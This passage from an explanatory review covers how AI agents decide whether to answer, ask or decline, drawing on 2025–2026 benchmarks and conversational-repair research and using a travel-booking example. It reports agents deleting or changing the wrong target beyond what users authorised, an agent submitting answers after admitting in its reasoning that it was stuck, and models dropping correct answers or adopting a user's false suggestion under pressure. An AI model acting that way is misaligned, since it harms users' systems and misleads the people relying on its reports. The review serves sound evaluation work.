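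The table gives later rates from two Artificial Analysis posts, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate | Post |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October |

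The developers of these models compete on largely the same benchmarks, yet the rates range from 4% to 59%. Right-or-wrong grading may encourage guessing, but developers' other choices evidently make a large difference too. A low rate isn't enough to recommend a model, because one that declined every question would score 0%. The test also covers only factual questions, so it doesn't measure how often an agent guesses what a user meant.

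### Showing a model its own sampled answers

Models usually choose between answering and abstaining without seeing how much their answers would vary. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, put that variation into the prompt. In their method, belief-augmented generation, the software samples ten answers to the user's question. It then gives the same model the question and all ten answers, and asks it to choose what to do and write the reply. The instructions are roughly these:

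- If the answers agree, reply directly.
- If they reflect different readings of the question, ask the user which one was meant.
- If they contradict each other on the facts, decline.

If the model asks a question and the user replies, the software samples ten more answers, and the model then either answers or declines. The method needs no training and works with closed models, but it takes up to 22 model calls.

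Baan and colleagues tested six models on 1,832 questions that people had typed into Google, of which 58.5% were ambiguous. For example, the female singer on "Gimme Shelter" could be Merry Clayton, who sang on the recording, or Lisa Fischer, who sang it on tour. Another model played the user, who had one of the meanings in mind. By default, the six models asked for clarification or declined to answer on only 3% of questions.

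The table shows accuracy on the questions each model did not decline. "Instructions only" means the model could answer, ask or decline but saw no samples. The last column gives the range over three versions of the prompt.

| Model | Default | Instructions only | With samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 33.9% | 41.5% | 41.7–44.7% |
| OLMo2-13B | 45.3% | 46.8% | 54.9–55.6% |
| OLMo3-7B | 24.7% | 29.5% | 39.8–52.9% |
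| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 34.6% | 40.8–60.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.1% | 42.8% | 58.8–63.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 67.4% | 68.4–69.8% |

Showing the samples to the models helped all of them, but Gemini, the strongest, gained only 1.0 to 2.4 points over instructions alone. Current models are stronger, so their gain could also be small.

Accuracy can also rise while the number of right answers falls, because it is measured only on the questions the model answers. If a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, then declines 40 questions of which it would have got 5 right, its accuracy goes from 40% to 35/60, or 58%. For the Qwen models, declining accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. Declining is still useful when the model would have answered wrongly, which was mostly the case. Qwen3-14B's default accuracy was 68.5% on the questions it chose to answer directly after seeing the samples, and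 12.2% on those it declined. With instructions only, the figures were 45.2% and 19.6%, so the samples made it much better at choosing which questions to decline.

Baan and colleagues suggest booking a trip from ambiguous instructions as a future test. For the travel program, the software could sample ten proposed tool calls without running them. The designer could also set a threshold in code outside the model, for instance by blocking the payment unless at least nine of the ten calls are for the same booking. Neither step would catch an error that all ten samples repeat.

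The models were much worse at choosing between asking and declining. When Gemini had seen the samples, 63.9% of the questions on which it asked for clarification were ambiguous, compared with 76.7% when it had only the instructions. Three of the other five models also did worse on this measure with the samples. When the sampled answers named different actors for the same film role, a model sometimes invented other versions of the film to explain the disagreement and asked the user which one they meant. Similarly, a travel program that had sampled change fees of $75 and $200 might ask the customer whether she wants the standard or the holiday fee, even though the airline has only one fee.

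## Clarifying questions

In tests by Baan and colleagues, models often asked users about disagreements that came from the models' own ignorance. An agent can avoid many of these questions by first estimating how much it would learn from the answer about what the user wants.

### Expected information gain

Expected information gain is the average amount by which the answer to a question would reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. It uses the same entropy formula as semantic entropy, but usually with logarithms to base 2, so the unit is the bit. If H(G) is the entropy over the user's possible goals, the expected information gain of a question q is

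EIG(q) = H(G) − Σ p(a | q) × H(G | q, a)

The sum over the possible answers a is the average entropy that would remain after an answer, with each answer weighted by its probability.

If the Boston and Denver bookings are equally likely, the travel program's uncertainty is 1 bit. "Do you mean Boston or Denver?" should remove all of it, a gain of 1 bit. "Would you like a window seat?" gives no information about which booking the customer means if they would give the same answer for either trip. The gain also depends on how the question is worded. With four equally likely bookings, "Is it the Boston one?" gains 0.81 bits on average, while "Which of these four is it?" gains 2 bits.

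Now suppose the customer's earlier messages make Boston 95% likely. The entropy is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 ≈ 0.29 bits, so even a perfect answer can gain at most 0.29 bits. With the costs used earlier to set thresholds, asking is worthwhile only when confidence is below 0.91, so the program should go ahead without asking.

### Why the largest doubt may not deserve a question

Expected information gain leaves out the burden of asking a question and the effect of the answer on the task, as *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out. The value of information instead measures how much the answer is expected to improve the result. The agent asks only if this improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

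Suppose the travel program has two doubts, and a question costs 2.

| Doubt | Probabilities | Entropy | Cost of a mistake | Expected cost of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle or window seat | 50–50 | 1 bit | 2 | 1 |
| Boston or Denver | 80–20 | 0.72 bits | 50 | 10 |

The agent is more uncertain about the seat than about the booking, measured in bits, but asking about the seat carries a penalty of 2 and can prevent a loss of at most 1. Asking about the booking can prevent a loss of up to 10.

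*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures this value exactly by turning each task into an optimisation problem. A solver computes how much each missing fact could change the best plan, so a fact that can't change the plan has no value, however uncertain the agent is about it.

A program that values each question separately can also miss a useful one. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that a question may be worth asking because its answer makes a better question possible. If the customer recognises neither booking, the program can ask who arranges her travel. The answer reveals nothing about the flight, but the program learns whom to ask next.

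### Questions the user cannot answer

If the customer doesn't know whether her ticket permits changes, she will say "I don't know" whether or not it does. Her reply doesn't change the program's probabilities, so the gain is zero and the question has wasted her time.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied such questions in software bug reports. They removed details from the reports and counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer. A typical reporter can say which version of Python she runs, but not the order in which the program's internal components run. The researchers trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, to write questions. They rewarded it for avoiding stock questions and questions the report already answered, and for asking about details that the user could supply and that mattered most for fixing bugs. A separate coding agent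 then used the answers on 250 reports.

| Source of the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, trained without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| No questions, complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

Without the reward for answerable questions, nearly all the benefit disappeared. The researchers attribute this to useless questions cluttering the agent's input. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain a 12-point drop. Something else may have gone wrong in that training run. Even with the reward, nearly two thirds of the agent's questions were about something the report already contained or the user could not supply.

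Agents also ask the wrong party when they misjudge why they are uncertain. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, collected 650 cases in which a model lacked documents, faced an ambiguous question or found the reasoning too hard. GPT-4o (2024) chose the right remedy in 49% of them. It recognised 76% of the ambiguous questions but only 19% of the cases with missing documents, and mostly proposed asking the user. If a user clearly asks for a yoga class in New York and the search returns results about London, a model might ask whether the user meant London when it should search again.

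### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the agent report two scores instead of one. At each step, a single model call produces the following, in this order:

1. The agent's reasoning.
2. A request uncertainty u, with an explanation. It is 0 if the request specifies everything, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing.
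3. The next action, which has to be a request for clarification if u is 0.5 or more.
4. A confidence that the action will make progress, with an explanation.

Both scores stay in the record for later steps. For "move my Friday flight to the morning", u should be at least 0.5, so the travel program asks a clarifying question. If the customer names the Boston flight but the program doesn't have the fare rules, u should be 0 and its confidence in the action should be low, so it should look them up.

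Matsnev tested the method with five models, including GPT-5.1 and GLM-4.7, on simulated shopping and household tasks. Half of the requests had information removed, such as a product's colour. An agent that asked about one of these received the original request. Agents using the two comparison methods could also ask questions, but they reported only one confidence score. The table averages the five models' results. F1 here penalises both unnecessary and missed questions. The last row shows calculated rather than experimental results.

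| Method | Shopping, F1 | Shopping, correct choices | Household, F1 | Household, correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, forgotten after each step | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| One score, kept in the record | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Two scores | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

Reporting two scores was clearly better than reporting one, but an agent that asked on every task would have had a higher F1 in shopping and about the same F1 in household tasks. The share of correct choices is more informative here. It shows that the two-score agents had some skill at deciding when to ask in household tasks but did no better than chance in shopping, where GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth or so of the incomplete requests. Separating the scores gives the agent a sensible rule, but the rule still depends on the model detecting missing information.

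The extra scores may also distract the model from the task. Across the study's five sets of tasks, average success was 28.6% with one forgotten score, 27.8% with one remembered score and 27.0% with two. Matsnev attributes the decline to the reasoning the model devotes to the scores, though differences this small could be due to chance.

### Training on information gain

Another approach is to train a model to ask informative questions. The formula for expected information gain needs a list of possible goals with probabilities, which nobody can write down for free-text requests. During training, however, the designer knows what the user wants. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use this to measure how far each exchange moves a model towards the true goal. The training has four steps:

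1. After the agent calls a tool, a small separate model, the clarifier, reads the record and generates several candidate outputs. Each is a question or a decision not to ask.
2. A simulated customer who knows the goal answers each question.
3. The software computes how probable the clarifier finds the text of the true goal with and without the exchange.
4. Training makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely.

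The reward for a question is

reward = (1/L) × [ln P(goal | record, question, answer) − ln P(goal | record)]

where L is the number of tokens in the goal. If the average log-probability per token rises from −1.2 to −0.9, the reward is 0.3, which means that each token of the goal has become about 1.35 times as probable. Not asking earns 0, so a question that confuses the clarifier scores worse than silence. In training, the simulated customer reveals details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. Otherwise the clarifier could earn rewards by asking "Can you tell me more?" every time.

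Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on 500 retail conversations. They tested it with vague requests on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. The table shows results with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the agent.

| Source of the questions | Average success | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 15.4% | 0 |
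| The clarifier before training | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| The clarifier trained on a model's ratings of question quality | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| The clarifier trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model | 18.1% | 3.9 |
| No questions, complete request | 18.0% | 0 |

The agent was so weak that even giving it the complete request raised its success by less than three points, and the trained clarifier achieved nearly all of that gain. With five different agents, the clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% and made runs only 0.3 steps longer. Each airline task counts for two percentage points, so individual figures are unreliable. But success rose for all five agents in both retail and airline tasks, including the airline tasks that the clarifier had never trained on.

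Like expected information gain, this reward has the fault of counting details of the goal that don't affect the result. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) reward a question for making the correct final answer more probable, which is closer to the value of information. They add a separate reward for asking only when the query is ambiguous. They found that prompting alone was not enough, because models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail.

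### Missing details in coding and database tasks

Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how agents without special training handle incomplete instructions. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents 150 coding tasks and 150 database tasks. People created three to five gaps in each task by removing details, making them ambiguous or contradicting them. For example, one task requires counting the "quick" pit stops in a racing database but doesn't define "quick". The agent can question a simulated expert, which gives the stored answer if the question is about one of the gaps and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

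In the table, success means that at least one of three attempts passed. HiL-Bench reports the share of gaps that an agent resolved by asking, not how often it asked.

| Model | Database: success with full information | Database: success when it had to ask | Database: gaps resolved | Coding: success with full information | Coding: success when it had to ask | Coding: gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
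| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

The agents almost never succeeded when they could not ask, so almost all of the success in the "had to ask" columns came from getting answers.

The success rates understate how well the agents asked, because a task passes only if the agent resolves every gap. An agent that resolves each of four gaps with probability 0.61 resolves all four in about 14% of attempts. It has about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, which is close to Claude's 39%.

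Most gaps became visible only after the agent started work. When Claude had only the description of a database task and could not open the database, it resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions, which improved both its questions and its ability to complete tasks. Training on database tasks helped with coding tasks, and vice versa, though each test set had only 30 tasks.

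### Acting on the wrong target

A missing detail does more harm when the agent can delete things. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents UnderSpecBench, which covers 69 families of server-administration tasks, such as deleting an old code branch or rolling back a release. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, which vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify the target and how much damage a mistake could do, while the system stays the same. The agents could act without confirmation, and software compared the system before and after each run.

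The table gives shares of all runs. OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are the programs that ran the models.

| Agent software and model | Asked the user | Right target and scope | Wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 20% | 16% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 21% | 13% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 11% | 25% | 20% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 32% | 16% | 24% |
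| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 2% | 37% | 32% |

DeepSeek-V4 nearly always acted, so it had the most correct actions and also the most wrong ones. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would rank it first. When agents acted, they acted on the wrong target or did more than the user had authorised in 56% to 68% of runs.

The precision of the target mattered most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 10% of the runs that acted changed something else. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", 75% did. The agents were somewhat more cautious with the vaguest references, acting in 60% of runs, compared with 71% when the target was exact. But they acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%).

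Codex-5.1-mini asked clarifying questions three times as often in its developer's own software as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the developer's software makes asking easier because it has a dedicated tool for it, but they did not test this separately. UnderSpecBench records only the agents' questions, so it can't show how much the answers would have helped.

### Long tasks with details removed

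Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) do measure that gain in *LHAW*. They took tasks that agents could at least partly complete and removed one or two details about the goal, the constraints, the data to use or the context, producing 285 incomplete versions. Each agent attempted these with and without a simulated user who knew the original instructions. The table covers coding tasks and tasks that use several online tools. Success again means that one of three attempts passed.

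| Model | Tools: runs with a question | Tools: success without and with answers | Coding: runs with a question | Coding: success without and with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% → 78% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
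| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

Success on the tool tasks was 87% to 100% with complete instructions, so answers recovered much of the loss but not all. On a third set of tasks, which simulated office work, the models asked questions in 18% to 87% of runs and gained only 4 to 7 points.

Pu and colleagues found that vague references such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while deleting the reference sometimes made the missing information easier to notice. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying an unclear goal would raise success by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 8 for unclear context.

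### When to ask

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a run. In 84 of the LHAW tasks, they gave the agent the missing detail at a set point, whether or not it had asked. Each point is a percentage of the length of an average run with complete instructions. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

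| Missing detail | Never given | Given at 10% | Given at 50% | Given at 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Data source, tool tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, coding | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Data source, coding | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On tool tasks, learning the goal helped almost as much 10% of the way through a run as at the start, but very little by the halfway point. These runs took 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark came at the first or second action.

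The evidence is weak for Gulati and colleagues' further conclusion that an answer after the midpoint of a run is worse than none. It rests largely on the 25% result when the agent was given a data source 90% of the way through the run, which is only about two cases out of 28 below the result with no answer. In coding, late answers still helped.

Their explanation for the decline is that the agent has already taken steps that depend on the missing detail:

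value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of steps so far that depend on the detail)

If 60% of the steps so far depended on knowing the goal, at most 40% of the answer's original value is left. The formula assumes the agent can't undo those steps. A coding agent can rewrite a file, which may be why late answers helped more there. A travel program that has already paid for the Boston flight fits that assumption better, and by then it has to repair the misunderstanding rather than prevent it.

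The researchers also ran 300 sessions of simulated office work in which the agent could decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude still succeeded more often than GPT-5.2, in 11% of sessions compared with 3%. Gulati and colleagues judge that all three missed the best time to ask. But on these office tasks, the timing of information about the goal had made no reliable difference, so their criticism relies on results from other kinds of work.

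In HiL-Bench, agents discovered most gaps only by working, but an agent can often still follow the advice to ask early if it explores before it changes anything. The travel program has to open the customer's account to discover that she has two bookings, and it can do this without risk. It should then ask before it searches for fares or pays.

### Too many questions

GPT-5.2 had or tied for the largest gain on both kinds of task in the LHAW table, but on the tool tasks its improvement per question was less than half that of the other models. Whether it asked too many questions depends on how much of a burden each question is.

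Pu and colleagues varied this burden by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 how busy the user was. They measured progress as the share of a task's checkpoints that the agent passed, averaged over 300 runs.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions | Gain in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

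The model asked 62 more questions with the standard prompt than with the busy-user prompt, which added 6.6 points. The next 80 questions added only 2.3 points. A sentence in the prompt can evidently change how often the model asks, but the designer still has to decide how many questions a better result is worth.

Extra questions can also stop helping. When Deng and colleagues raised the limit on questions, average success rose from about 15% to 21%, but beyond a certain point more questions made runs longer without improving the results. Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw a similar plateau with bug reports, where users could answer a smaller share of the questions when the lists were longer.

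The rate of asking is a poor measure by itself. *CLEAT* (2026) presents an agent that asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering in 84% of all cases. Other agents asked at similar rates but differed considerably in how often they chose correctly. HiL-Bench penalises unnecessary questions in its main score, but the reward that Trinh and colleagues used for training was more lenient. It gave 0.3 for a question about a real gap and −0.1 for a useless one, so asking increased the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a gap was above 25%. An agent trained this way may ask three useless questions for every useful one.

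### Simulated users

All of these studies that answered the agent's questions used software to do it. A simulated user replies at once, remembers the original instructions perfectly and never gets annoyed. A real customer may answer an hour later, misread the question or give an unclear answer, such as "yes" to "Boston or Denver?", so the measured gains are probably too high. A strict simulator can also make the gains look too small. The one in HiL-Bench rejects any question that doesn't target a stored gap, while a helpful colleague might respond to a broad question by explaining what the agent needed.

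Researchers introduce another bias when they create incomplete tasks by deleting part of a complete instruction, because a correct answer then always exists and the simulated user always has it. People also leave out details because they haven't decided or don't care, and tasks made this way don't cover those cases. For example, a customer who asks for a morning flight may have no preference between 7:00 and 10:30 until she sees the prices. The program would do better to show her the two flights than to ask what time she wants.

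## Repairing misunderstandings and negotiating meaning

Suppose the travel program asks "Boston or Denver?" and the customer, reading in a hurry, answers "yes". The program takes that to mean Boston and moves the flight, but she wanted Denver. Some misunderstandings will happen however well a program chooses its questions, so the program and the customer need a way to notice and fix them.

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites research that found people repair misunderstandings about once every 1.4 minutes in conversation, in similar forms across very different languages. The same review cites evidence that people are less likely to start a repair when they know they are addressing a machine, so an agent can't rely on its users to point out misunderstandings.

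### Who notices the trouble and who fixes it

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) is the standard account of conversational repair. It draws on recordings of everyday talk and uses "repair" for the handling of any problem in speaking, hearing or understanding, even when nobody has made an error. It distinguishes starting a repair from completing it. The speaker whose words caused the problem or the listener can do either step, which gives four types of repair.

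| Who notices | Who fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | The customer writes "my Thursday flight, sorry, Friday" |
| Listener | Speaker | The program asks which flight, and she answers "Boston" |
| Speaker | Listener | She can't remember the name of the airport, and the program supplies it |
| Listener | Listener | She mentions her "Dallas flight", and the program corrects this to Denver |

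Listeners who notice a problem usually point it out and let the speaker fix it. They often wait a moment first, in case the speaker notices too. It is sensible for the travel program to leave the correction to the customer, because she knows what she meant. If she mentions a Dallas flight and has none, the program should tell her so instead of assuming she meant Denver.

Nearly all repairs start within three turns: the turn that caused the trouble, the reply, and the first speaker's next turn. In the flight example, the customer can write "No, I meant Denver" in the third turn, but only if the program's reply shows how it understood her. The reply "Your Boston flight now leaves at 8:40" lets her see the mistake, which she couldn't do if it left out "Boston".

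Schegloff and colleagues also ranked the ways a listener can start a repair by how precisely they locate the problem. The weakest is "What?", followed by question words such as "Where?", a partial repeat with a question word ("To where?"), a partial repeat alone ("Friday?") and a proposed meaning ("You mean the Boston flight?"). People prefer the stronger forms and sometimes break off a weak one to switch to a stronger one. A program that has found two bookings should therefore name them, because "Sorry, I didn't understand" leaves out that information.

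### Repair strategies for an agent

*Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) distinguishes two ways a system can fail to understand a speaker. In a non-understanding, the system gets no interpretation at all, so it can detect the problem at once. In a misunderstanding, it gets a wrong interpretation and has to detect the error some other way. Of 8,278 turns that callers spoke to Bohus and Rudnicky's telephone system for reserving conference rooms, 17.0% led to non-understandings and 13.5% to misunderstandings.

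The travel program could use six strategies.

| Strategy | What the program does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat back | Writes "Friday morning, then" before its next question | The customer could easily spot a misread detail |
| Offer two readings | Asks "The flight to Boston or the one to Denver?" | Few meanings are possible |
| Rephrase | Asks "Do you want to leave earlier on the same day?" | The wording is unclear but the program has a guess |
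| Confirm before acting | Shows the city, new time and fee, and waits for approval | The action is costly or hard to reverse |
| Undo | Restores the Boston booking, then moves the Denver one | The mistake emerges after the change |
| Narrow the task | Lists the morning flights to both cities and changes nothing | Questions have not settled the doubt |

Repeating a customer's request back to her is an implicit confirmation, which takes effect unless she objects. It takes her almost no effort, but her silence may only mean that she didn't read the message. An explicit confirmation requires an answer, so it is better suited to payments.

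Undoing takes the most work. After "No, I meant Denver", the program has to:

1. Identify the assumption that the correction replaces, here that she meant Boston.
2. Find every step that depended on it, such as the fare search, the payment and the change.
3. Reverse the steps it can, and tell her about any it can't, such as a non-refundable fee.
4. Return to her original request with the new meaning, keeping what still holds, such as "morning".
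5. Check both bookings in the database before confirming anything.

Telephone systems commonly apologised and repeated the question after the first failure, gave more help after the second, and transferred the caller to a person after the third. Bohus and Rudnicky call such rules uninformed because they ignore the cause of the failure. Most errors in their data came from speech recognition, where saying the same thing again may work. But some callers used words that the system lacked. It accepted "cancel reservation" and "delete reservation" but not "erase reservation", so repeating "erase" would have failed again. Asking for a repeat is nearly always useless for a program that reads typed text, since it will receive the same words.

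Other callers asked for things the system could not do. About half of these requests were attempts at repair, in which callers tried to go back or correct the system, such as "You got the wrong day!" Providing a way to make repairs is not enough if users forget it exists. Participants had heard that they could say "Help" at any time, but they did so in only 7 of 226 sessions. When the travel program confirms the change, it should therefore mention that the user can undo it.

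One of the system's ten strategies was to move on, either to a simpler question or to a concrete suggestion. For example, if it could not tell whether the caller wanted a small or a large room, it proposed a particular room. A later trial with a robot tour guide suggested that people enjoy a conversation more when the system moves on than when it asks them to repeat themselves. Moving on is safe when the next step is a suggestion, but a program that moves on by paying for a flight is acting on a guess.

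### Who does the repairing in chat logs

A language model can interpret almost any text in some way, so its failures are more often misunderstandings, which users have to catch. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in logs from two chatbot services, WildChat and Bing Chat, and compared them with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant. A small language model labelled every turn, and its labels matched human labels fairly well.

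| | Chatbot as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users' turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistants' turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Assistants' turns that answer more than the user asked | 45% | 5% |
| Users' follow-up questions for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |

According to the paper's summary, chatbots were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification, but the humans in that comparison are the chatbots' own users. People who played assistants clarified as rarely as the chatbots did. The users they talked to had less to clear up, perhaps because the conversations were about well-defined bookings. The logs support the claim that users do most of the clarifying more strongly than the claim that chatbots ask less often than a human assistant would.

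Users also made repairs more often with chatbots, though the size of the difference is uncertain. The paper reports that repairs made up 18% of users' turns with chatbots and 3% in the human conversations, but a later remark implies that the chatbot rate was below 10.7%. The 10.7% is the share of WildChat sessions in which users restarted a task from the previous half hour with a corrected or reworded instruction. Counting only finished conversations would miss these failures.

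Signs of trouble, such as a repair or a rewording, were more likely right after an earlier one. In WildChat, 12% of conversations showed such a sign at the first opportunity. After a turn that showed one, the chance that the next turn would too was 30%. The first failure may not have caused the second, because a hard request can cause both.

Shaikh and colleagues then built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages. They trained a model to forecast from the first message alone whether the user would later have to repair, clarify or follow up, and selected the messages with the most confident correct forecasts. The models they tested, from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation, acted correctly on 96% of the messages that needed no question but on only 2% of those that did. With a forecaster choosing which kind of question to ask, a small Llama model reached 54% overall accuracy, at least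 27 points above any model without that help.

Users would probably notice less improvement than this gain suggests. The forecaster was weak on ordinary messages, with an AUROC of 0.61, and the benchmark consists of messages that were easy for similar forecasters. Nobody measured whether the questions led to better answers.

### How models respond to a user's objection

When the customer does object, the program should change its answer only if that answer was wrong. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested this with 2,511 arithmetic problems that have an answer and 2,600 that have none, such as one with −6 crayons in each row. After a model answered, they sent one of three follow-ups: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer included, or "Shouldn't it be 36?", where 36 was never the right answer.

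The ranges in the table cover the different follow-ups. For an impossible problem, a right answer was one that declined to give a number.

| Model | Right at first, solvable | Right at first, impossible | Right answers kept, solvable | Wrong answers fixed, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98% | 13–46% |
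| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 63–92% | About 20–30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 95% | 18% | 57–69% | 45–52% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept nearly all their right answers to solvable problems, but they also repeated between 72% and 92% of their wrong answers, so objecting to a wrong answer seldom helped. DeepSeek changed its answers to solvable problems too readily. Out of 1,000, it would get about 950 right at first, but a plain "Are you sure?" would then make about 410 of those answers wrong and correct fewer than 40 of the other 50. On the impossible problems, where most of its first answers were wrong, the same readiness to change raised its average accuracy from 18% to 54%.

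Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to revising its answers for good reasons, but it was easily misled when a problem had no answer. After the misleading suggestion, it gave the answer 36 on 1,127 of the 2,600 impossible problems, roughly 200 times as often as after the other follow-ups. On solvable problems, it kept 98% of its right answers despite the same suggestion. The suggestion noticeably influenced every model except GPT-4o.

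These are older models, and the test covers only arithmetic, where the user has no special knowledge. In the flight example, by contrast, the customer knows best which trip she meant, so the program should accept "No, Denver" at once. If she writes "Shouldn't the fee be $25?", it should look up the fee again, since her message is a reason to check but not evidence of the price. A designer can write the surrounding code to send corrections about the request to the undo procedure and corrections about facts to a new search.

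### Agreeing on a vocabulary before work starts

Two agents can also misunderstand each other. Suppose the travel program asks the airline's agent for a "flexible" ticket, meaning one that allows free changes. The airline's agent uses the word for any ticket that allows changes, even for a fee. The message is well formed, so neither agent detects a problem, and the customer discovers it when she has to pay for a change.

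Most standards for messages between agents do little to prevent misunderstandings. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 18 standards and finds good support for delivering and formatting messages, but only a few, such as A2A and Agora, explicitly provide for clarification. MCP, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, leaves clarification to the developer.

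Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues (2025), in *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, propose two additional layers. One standardises the kinds of message, such as a request or a refusal. The other deals with meaning, and starts with what they call a semantic handshake:

1. The travel program lists the vocabularies it supports, with version numbers. Each is a machine-readable file that defines tasks, terms and required details.
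2. The airline's agent picks one that it also supports.
3. The program locks the choice, and the software on both sides checks all later messages against it.

If the program then asks for a flight to "New York", the check fails because the vocabulary requires an airport code and the city has several airports. The software sends a question about that one field before any booking starts. If a term has no definition, the agents negotiate one and can add it to the vocabulary. Large groups of agents would vote on changes to the shared vocabulary.

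Fleming and colleagues tested only the checking and the questions about unclear fields. The handshake, the negotiation of new terms and the voting are untested designs. The table shows accuracy on ambiguous requests when the model had to guess, when it could ask in its own words, and when it had the vocabulary check.

| Task and model | Guess | Free question | Vocabulary check |
|---|---|---|---|
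| General questions, Claude Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| General questions, Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Flight requests, Claude Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Flight requests, Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |

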